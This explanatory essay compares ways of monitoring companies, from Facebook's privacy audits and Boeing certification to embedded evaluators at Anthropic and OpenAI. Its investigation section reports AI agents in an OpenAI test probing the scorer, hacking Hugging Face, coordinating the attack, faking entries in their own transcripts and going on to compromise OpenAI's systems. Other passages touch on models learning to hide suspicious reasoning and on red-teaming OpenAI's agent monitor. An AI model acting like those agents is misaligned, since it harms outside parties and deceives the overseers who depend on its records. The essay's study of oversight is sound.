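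The assessment also left out some companies that Facebook had bought. When the FTC asked about them in June 2015, Facebook (2015) replied that the order covered only the practices of Facebook, Inc. PwC confirmed that it had excluded affiliates that operated independently, except where they used Facebook's controls. It addressed this answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and left Facebook to forward it, although it offered to speak to the FTC directly. When the FTC asked about acquisitions again two years later, PwC's reply mostly confirmed that Facebook's answer was consistent with the assessment. The FTC later released these letters with long passages blacked out, so outsiders cannot tell which affiliates PwC had excluded.

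#### The Cambridge Analytica period

The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, mostly through a personality quiz app that collected information about the people who installed it and their Facebook friends. *FOIA Cases*, by the privacy group EPIC, dates the collection to between 2014 and 2016, within the periods of two PwC assessments that EPIC obtained under freedom of information law. In the second assessment, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" (EPIC, 2018).

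Facebook already knew about the data collection by then. AP's *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018) noted that the published report did not make clear whether Facebook had told PwC. If it had not, PwC's dependence on what management said would explain much of the failure. But *The Guardian* had reported on the data collection in December 2015, so PwC could have asked about it even if Facebook had not mentioned it. The FTC redacted the 54-page report so heavily before releasing it that the public could not tell exactly what PwC had studied. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told reporters that the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap".

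In July 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by using deceptive disclosures and settings, which let apps collect the data of users' friends. It also alleged that Facebook had done too little about apps it knew were violating its policies.

Under a new order, Facebook's assessor must now gather its own facts and do its own sampling and testing, and must not rely primarily on what Facebook's managers assert (FTC, 2019). Facebook may not misrepresent anything to the assessor. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, which reports directly to a privacy committee of Facebook's board.

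MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* reports that an assessment under the new order found "gaps and weaknesses" in Facebook's response but credited the company's commitment to rebuilding its privacy programme. The new rules may not explain why this report was franker, because PwC had already become more critical under the old ones. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reports that PwC's 2019 assessment found, among other problems, that Facebook had mismanaged employees' privacy training. By then the scandal was public, and another clean report would probably have damaged PwC's reputation. The stronger argument for the new rules is that they would help an assessor find problems that aren't yet public.

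### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause particular kinds of catastrophe. A report from summer 2025 covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later disaster. METR reviewed this report and could see the passages Anthropic planned to hide from the public.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team received the full and redacted versions of the report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier tests. Anthropic gave this access by agreement, whereas the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give their auditors access to relevant data and premises.

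METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. In one answer, Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for suspicious reasoning may learn to stop writing it down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A monitor that could not ask follow-up questions would have repeated the mistake.

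Other answers were harder to check. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model. It was allowed to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but managed to interview only one before publication. It could publish its list of assumptions but not Anthropic's responses.

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions by four criteria:

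- how much Anthropic had removed
- whether METR agreed with the public reasons for removing it
- whether the redactions balanced Anthropic's legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency
- whether any of the removed material affected METR's disagreements with the report

METR found that the redactions were small and, on balance, justified, and that Anthropic had marked each one in place. The redactions mostly concerned training methods and differences between models. METR did recommend a public summary of the evidence that the new model was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor, and Anthropic added some information about it. Readers still have to rely on METR's judgment of passages they can't see, but METR has less reason than Anthropic to want them hidden.

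#### Anthropic's power to block publication

Anthropic could also review METR's text before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement. METR understood that the purpose was to catch confidential information, and Anthropic made no changes to the 2025 review.

The 2026 terms explicitly allowed Anthropic to block publication entirely. METR disclosed this veto in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), attributed it to the pilot stage of the process, and said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. Anthropic did let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, which weakened the veto because people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

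Anthropic did not use the veto or its right to redact, even though the review was unflattering. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence, and it called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 employees in a survey thought the model met the danger threshold, but METR learned from correspondence that one of them had never directly answered the survey's most important question.

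METR expected Anthropic to correct this claim, so it removed the criticism from its updated review and explained the removal in an appendix. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had improved its report. Sharing drafts can usefully prompt such changes, but outsiders can easily mistake the resulting milder review for a sign of pressure on the monitor. METR's account of what changed lets them tell the difference.

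Checking redactions does not cover everything a company leaves out. The 2026 report had no marked redactions for METR to judge, but it relied heavily on internal evidence that Anthropic did not publish. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, and some were trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators found after six days at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra worked for METR. Greenblatt worked for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and was under contract to METR for the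 investigation. The three investigators took no payment from OpenAI but used free access to its models worth about $400,000.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they cooperated. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. This is reasonable to study, although a yes would shift some of the blame from OpenAI to the test's designers.

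The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. Only days earlier, METR had called this a central question for such investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The period under study ended on 13 July, but Greenblatt (2026) noted that agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that date. OpenAI's own 37-page report covered more of the events, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside investigators did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it.

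#### What the first records missed

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. On their first visit, which lasted two days, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and later about 200 more. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the break-in.

The investigators then tested how complete this collection was. The agents had coordinated the attack on a shared message board, and the investigators had a nearly full copy of it. They took 15 messages about the attack and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

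OpenAI invited the investigators back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had selected these with a simpler search, similar to one the investigators had proposed. The investigators estimated that they now had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. On this third visit, they also learned that agents had faked some of the entries in their own transcripts. The investigators would probably have missed this if they had published after the second visit.

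OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the extra records, since it could have held the investigators to the original two days. But the investigators found the gap only because they had a second source to compare with the transcripts. The engineer who receives 12 balcony certificates could make a similar check by asking for the testing laboratory's invoices.

Even with the extra visits, the three investigators could not read all of the transcripts, which numbered more than a thousand and in many cases ran to millions of tokens. They delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. Greenblatt estimated that Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the agents' activity in the incident. The analysis agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and the investigators could not rule out that some of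 the analysis agents had lied.

The investigators also could not run new tests on the main model involved. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted this model and that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a dangerous model may have been sensible, but it prevented the obvious experiment of rerunning the hacking test with clearer instructions to see whether the agents attacked again.

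#### Drafts, redactions and future access

The investigators were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The private version contained more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The investigators and OpenAI exchanged drafts for over three weeks. After OpenAI commented, the investigators corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

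The report's writers stated at the top that, except where the report said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. In a footnote, they admitted that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they had been aware their conduct might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They said this influenced their "judgment calls" while drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions, but they stood by their substantive findings.

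OpenAI had the right to edit *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but the report is not flattering, since it describes about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacking another company. A commenter on the forum LessWrong therefore went a little too far in arguing that nobody should call such a report independent, because the investigators' future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The agreed scope probably limited the report more than the editing did, since it kept the investigators from judging OpenAI's safeguards at all.

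Mother Jones reported that OpenAI has kept some of these controls in its later agreements with outside assessors, and that it can withhold information from Apollo Research and choose which staff Apollo speaks to.

### Why companies want to redact

Companies have good reasons for keeping some findings out of public reports. If an evaluator finds a prompt that makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, publishing the prompt would help people who want to grow one. A description of a company's training methods could save a competitor months of work, and details of its defences could help someone steal a model. A company would probably share very little with an evaluator who insisted on publishing everything.

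Evaluators can also lose confidential material by accident. METR (2026) disclosed that in March of that year an attacker stole a key to its account for publicly available models. One of its researchers had built an online dashboard with a fault that silently switched off the login, which left the dashboard open to the internet for several days. The researcher had no access to sensitive data. METR also disclosed that some sensitive model outputs had been accessible in principle, but it believes that no attacker reached them. A company that knew about this could reasonably limit what it let METR take away.

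These reasons justify less secrecy than some contracts impose. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's agreements with outside testers. The agreements require testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and they define confidential information to include everything an unreleased model produces, the tester's own work and the terms of the agreement. A tester who signed this could not report that an unreleased model had failed a safety test, or explain her silence, unless OpenAI agreed.

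OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has approved detailed reports by METR and Apollo. Under one of the extracts, confidentiality for everything except trade secrets ends after two years, by which time OpenAI may have replaced the model several times.

### Types of redaction right

A general veto lets the company block all or part of a report for any reason. A closed list lets it remove only certain kinds of material, such as dangerous instructions, security details and trade secrets. A third kind of term lets the monitor say publicly whether the removed material matters to its conclusions. This right can accompany a broad right to redact, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation. The table applies each term to an invented report on an AI model.

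| Finding in the draft | General veto | Closed list | Broad redaction, but the monitor may comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording that unlocks instructions for growing a virus | Company can remove it | Company can remove it | Company can remove it, and the monitor can say that its conclusions don't depend on the wording |
| The safety filter missed 30 of 100 attacks | Company can remove it | It stays, unless the company can show that the number would help attackers | Company can remove it, but the monitor can say that an important result is missing |
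| Managers ignored two warnings from staff | Company can remove it | It stays | Company can remove it, but the monitor can say that important information is missing |
| The report as a whole | Company can block it | Company must let it appear | Company must let it appear, perhaps with large gaps |

A closed list of permitted redactions protects readers best if its categories are narrow and a neutral party settles disputes. If the company decides what counts as a trade secret, it could classify the filter's failure rate as a trade secret. A deadline for the company's review also helps, because a company that spends four months reviewing a draft can release its model before the public reads the criticism.

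The right to comment on redactions is easier to negotiate, since the company keeps control over the details. It also discourages unnecessary redactions, because readers who learn that something important is missing may imagine worse than the truth. But it only works if the monitor is willing to use it against a company whose cooperation it wants next year. A monitor that also had a closed list would depend less on that willingness, because its most important findings would usually stay in the report anyway.

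### Testing without permission

Some researchers avoid all of these conditions by working without the company's cooperation. In 2013 a team at West Virginia University fitted measuring equipment to Volkswagen diesel cars, drove them on ordinary roads and found one emitting up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's software recognised official laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. The researchers needed only the cars and the equipment, so Volkswagen could not edit their draft or withdraw their access.

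Online services are harder to test this way, because they run on the company's computers. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of researchers at New York University who were studying political advertising. Volunteers had installed the team's browser extension, which copied the ads Facebook showed them. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy in line with its FTC order. An FTC official replied that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

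To find out whether an AI model's safeguards work, researchers have to try to break them, which many companies' terms of use forbid. A company may suspend the account of someone who asks a chatbot for bomb-making instructions fifty times, and it cannot easily tell whether that person is a researcher. The possibility of a lawsuit could keep a doctoral student who can't afford a lawyer from publishing, even if no company ever sued.

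In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and other researchers proposed a safe harbour for this work. AI companies would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that followed rules on disclosing flaws responsibly, and would protect such researchers from losing their accounts. Some companies already offered legal protection to people who reported security bugs, and the proposal would extend this to research on how models behave, such as whether they give biased or dangerous answers.

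The main objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and his co-authors suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet applicants, so that companies would not choose their own critics. Vetting would favour people at well-known institutions. Companies could also review suspensions and restore the accounts of genuine researchers, and these reviews matter for researchers outside those institutions.

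A company's promise also cannot bind prosecutors. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would not charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. But the policy concerns security flaws and might not cover someone testing whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women.

A safe harbour gives outsiders no new access to internal records or unreleased models. Researchers with ordinary accounts could have tested GPT-5.6 Sol once it was public, but they could not have tested the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack or read its transcripts.

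## Monitors who work inside the company they assess

The West Virginia team could measure the emissions from Volkswagen's cars, but it could not find out who had ordered the software or who else at the company knew about it. A monitor working inside Volkswagen might have read the emails and asked the engineers. Aviation regulators, bank regulators and AI companies have placed monitors inside companies to learn such things.

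A monitor who works inside a company learns more about it but also becomes more dependent on it. An inspector who spends six months in a housebuilder's site office might hear over lunch that a load of concrete arrived three hours late and the crew poured it anyway, which no drawing would have shown her. She would hear it because people like her and have stopped watching what they say. If she reported it, they would become guarded again, and the builder might take back her pass. She might also come to believe, like everyone around her, that late concrete is usually fine.

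How much working inside a company affects a monitor's independence depends partly on who employs the monitor. Boeing's in-house certifiers work for Boeing, resident bank examiners work for public bodies, and most of the evaluators now entering AI companies work for nonprofits.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new airliner. It has too few engineers to check everything itself, so it lets manufacturers' employees do part of the work on its behalf, a practice called delegated certification. Until 2009 the FAA appointed individual Boeing engineers, who dealt directly with FAA specialists. It then authorised Boeing as an organisation, which meant that Boeing chose the engineers and Boeing managers supervised them.

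A Boeing engineer who checks compliance for the FAA might have to decide whether a warning light meets the rules. When she signs the form, she acts for the FAA, but Boeing pays her salary and decides whether to promote her. If she refuses to sign, the aircraft may be late, and the manager who has to explain the delay may also write her appraisal.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. A September 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives described problems that some of the Boeing engineers who did certification work on the FAA's behalf had known about and not passed on to the agency. In a 2012 simulator test, for example, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted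 MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds.

The committee also published results from an internal Boeing survey of November 2016, which a whistleblower had supplied. Among the delegated employees who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, so it does not show how many people approved something they should have rejected. Still, the concern about reporting is a serious problem for the FAA, because it relied on these employees to report pressure.

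Besides failures in delegation, the committee described cases in which FAA managers, who worked for the government rather than Boeing, overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. One case concerned protecting the 737 MAX's rudder cables from engine debris.

#### Reforms since 2020

Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each new member of Boeing's certification unit, and it assigns its own advisers to them. Company supervisors who harass or interfere with the unit's members can face fines. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must also examine the assumptions about pilots' behaviour on which the feature is based.

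These reforms gave the FAA a say in who joins the unit, but Boeing still paid its members. In 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 members, and about a third reported pressure or other obstacles to being open with the regulator. In February 2024 an expert panel required by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation. The panel thought managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first.

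The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing, and in May 2025 it renewed the company's authority for three years. That September, after several years of issuing all final airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and 787 itself, the FAA began letting Boeing issue some of them again, in alternate weeks.

The FAA's main argument for delegation is capacity. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that taking back all the work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Defenders of delegation can also cite the safety of American airlines, which had one passenger death in an accident in the decade after February 2009. That record is some evidence that employees of the assessed party can sometimes do useful checking, but many things contributed to it, and it doesn't show that the engineers were free to say no.

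### Resident examiners in banks

Large American banks have long had government examiners working in their offices. The Federal Reserve or another public body pays the examiners, and the bank can neither choose nor dismiss them. They have a legal right to see its records. Banks pay fees towards the cost of supervision, and some pay a surcharge if examiners rate them poorly, but a bank cannot withhold its fees to punish an examiner. By the earlier calculation, an examiner should lose almost nothing by reporting honestly.

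In 2009, after the financial crisis, Federal Reserve Bank of New York president William Dudley asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to lead a review of why the bank's supervisors had missed so much. Beim's team interviewed New York Fed staff, who described excessive deference to the banks they supervised. One person told the team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Examiners needed bank employees to explain things and did not want to spoil the relationship by pressing too hard.

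Beim also found that staff were reluctant to contradict their superiors, so an examiner who pressed a bank could not count on support from her own office. His evidence is limited because people who have just lived through a disaster may exaggerate how visible its causes were. The review also did not compare resident examiners with examiners who worked elsewhere, so some of the deference might have developed even if the examiners had not worked inside the banks.

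A later dispute raised the same concern. The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra in 2011 and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. She said the New York Fed fired her the following year for refusing to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed said it fired her because of her performance. A court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding who was right.

Regulators commonly limit familiarity by rotating the lead examiners at large banks, typically after about five years. US law also bars senior examiners from working for a bank they examined until a year after they leave the regulator. Both measures reduce examiners' knowledge, since a new examiner has to learn how a very complicated bank works.

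According to the French technology site Clubic, Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The evaluators have the advantage of being able to publish their findings, while examiners' findings about individual banks normally stay confidential. But the evaluators are weaker in most other respects. An examiner can enter a bank without an invitation, demand documents, and rely on an agency that can order the bank to change. If examiners with those powers deferred to banks, evaluators who enter AI companies by agreement have at least as much reason to defer to them.

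### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow the improvement of its models. The first step of his plan was to embed outside evaluators in the companies. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express on the talks that followed.

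Six days later, in the post that named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, Anthropic described the planned access as comparable to an employee's. Evaluators would observe models being trained, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to staff. They could then verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments. This differs from testing a model, because an evaluator could find that a model behaves well in every test and also that managers had skipped a review they had promised.

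In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge to give evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the end of September. The one-page accord included independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but did not specify how to conduct it, so a company could satisfy the accord with much less than its chief executive had promised.

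### Bargaining over publication

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, despite the pledges, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry proprietary information to rivals, which is a reasonable fear when the same few organisations assess several competitors.

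One source described two possible precautions: company employees could watch the embedded teams, and an evaluator embedded at one company could be barred from working at another at the same time. The first would protect secrets but make engineers less candid, since few will admit in front of a manager that a safety test was rushed. The second seems less harmful, though it would quickly use up the scarce supply of experts.

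Anthropic replied that the claim about editorial control did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and chose what to publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. One of Reuters' sources said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

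OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether there were major redactions.

OpenAI had not followed that practice in a trial that ran from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The researchers were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the vulnerabilities they found. The public got a broad summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. A short summary was defensible, because a detailed public account of how to evade a monitoring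 system would be dangerous. Preventing the evaluators from mentioning redactions is harder to defend, because it protects no secret about the system.

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators with privileged access know "that it comes at a cost". This can be true even if the company never threatens them, because they know the company decides whether to give them access again.

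### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that the aim was to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space. They can use internal systems roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, another Reuters report. Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may work for other companies. Clubic adds that Anthropic will generally try to share architecture details if an assessment requires them, after an internal check. Anthropic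 also encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

That encouragement could be more valuable than any database access. An outsider can request only documents they already know exist, but an employee who can talk freely may mention a problem the evaluator hadn't thought to ask about.

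Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. These terms are much better than the spring's, which let Anthropic block an entire METR review. METR has also agreed to isolate the team, so colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's material.

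METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its donors include individuals, philanthropic organisations and public institutions such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Because METR is not short of money, Anthropic would gain little leverage by offering it a fee, but METR could still lose its access.

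#### Lower tiers of access

Anthropic is building three tiers of access for evaluators. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. In the top tier, they have similar publication rights and employee-like access. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier.

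SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Faculty, an Accenture business, was to do broader work, including adversarial testing, but in mid-October Anthropic described all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR has.

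It is sensible to give a new evaluator limited access at first, so that Anthropic can see whether it keeps secrets and has the skills and resources for the work. But the prospect of more access also gives the evaluator a reason to please Anthropic. If SecureBio's review of the August report is harsh, Anthropic will still decide whether SecureBio sees more next time, and it might block the review altogether. A published rule for expanding access, based on security and competence, would at least let outsiders notice if a critical evaluator stayed at the lowest level.

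Anthropic also says that evaluators should not depend on it financially. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, an exception the company explains by saying that no pooled or government fund exists yet.

### METR's November reports

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November, after its people had spent eleven weeks there. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this work was separate from the embedded-evaluator pledge and had begun well before the pledge. The reports are nevertheless the best evidence so far of what a monitor can learn, and then tell the public, after a long stay inside a frontier AI company.

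The first, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data.

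METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many AI benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

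Internal access led METR to a higher estimate than the 1.7 times Anthropic had already published with one of its models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explained that the difference arose because METR included models Anthropic had not yet released. An outsider without access to those models could not have made the correction. The benchmark estimate is still uncertain, since METR got only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers.

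METR does not appear to have adopted its hosts' opinions. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because the answers took little effort and partly because faster individuals do not speed up a whole company by the same factor. Before it had people inside Anthropic, METR (2026) had already objected to the sample size, questions and framing of the company's staff survey in its May review of an earlier risk report.

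In the second November report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also disagreed with Anthropic in part. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already. The two reports show that evaluators can share an office with a company for eleven weeks without writing a flattering report. They cannot rule out subtler deference, since METR could have dropped other criticisms without outsiders ever knowing.

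#### How much Anthropic redacted

Readers cannot check most of the case for the main conclusion because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider right than the one it announced for the embedded team in October. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

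McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that appeared in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details of what was driving the acceleration were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

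The second reason is a good one if it is true of the passages Anthropic removed, but both reasons can apply to the same material. If a training method saves six months, that saving makes it both a trade secret and a danger, so readers cannot tell which reason led to a particular redaction. METR can tell the public that important evidence is missing, but it cannot give them enough information to form their own view. The loss is worse because researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, and other experts might have read it differently.

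The October terms should in theory limit such redactions, since they allow Anthropic to redact only narrow categories of information. But a category such as "information that could accelerate competitors" might sound narrow and still cover nearly everything in a report on the speed of AI research.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November under the title "Our first phase of embedded assessments". It chose the organisations and gave each a different subject.

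Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, according to Apollo's terms as quoted by thezvi. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* noted that Apollo had not given a start date when it announced the project.

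METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results it produces. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. The largest run is a sensible place to look, and OpenAI is unlikely to have picked it to make itself look good, but METR won't be able to say how common the problems are elsewhere in the company. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle to an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they haven't agreed on its scope.

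Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI runs for deception and similar behaviour after training. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The table compares METR's October agreement with the two OpenAI agreements that have the fullest public terms.

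| Question | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which must also approve individual staff |
| What does the company provide? | Hardware and office space; METR accepts no funding from AI companies | Computing power | Computing power, devices and workspace, but no payment |
| How large is the team? | Six | Six | Not announced |
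| How long will it stay? | No end date reported | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Which systems can it reach? | Roughly those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, with three exclusions | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Which staff can it reach? | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others | Researchers who can provide context |
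| What can the company redact? | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Can the evaluator comment on redactions? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

#### Models the public has not seen

Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally and can read that model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models.

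Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests catch 90% of deceptive answers from a released model but only 40% from a newer internal one. Transluce could publish only the first figure, and the public would probably conclude that the tests work well. Its general right to say that restrictions affected its conclusions might help, but a vague warning is easy to ignore beside a figure of 90%.

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee, directly if necessary. This is a useful safeguard against a manager who wants to suppress a finding, but the committee belongs to the same organisation. The arrangement does not help a hospital or a government that wants to know how well OpenAI supervises its newest model.

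Transluce can request more access during its assessment. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how that affected its conclusions. If every embedded evaluator did this, readers could compare how open the companies are. Companies would also have more reason to approve requests, because they would expect any refusal to be published.

#### Approved staff and attestation

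Apollo can talk to OpenAI employees on an approved list. NPR reported that if anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off one weekend while agents were running. If the engineer is not on the list, OpenAI will learn of the approach before Apollo hears the details. If he is on the list, Apollo can listen to his account, but it also needs either logs that show the gap or a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to give a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

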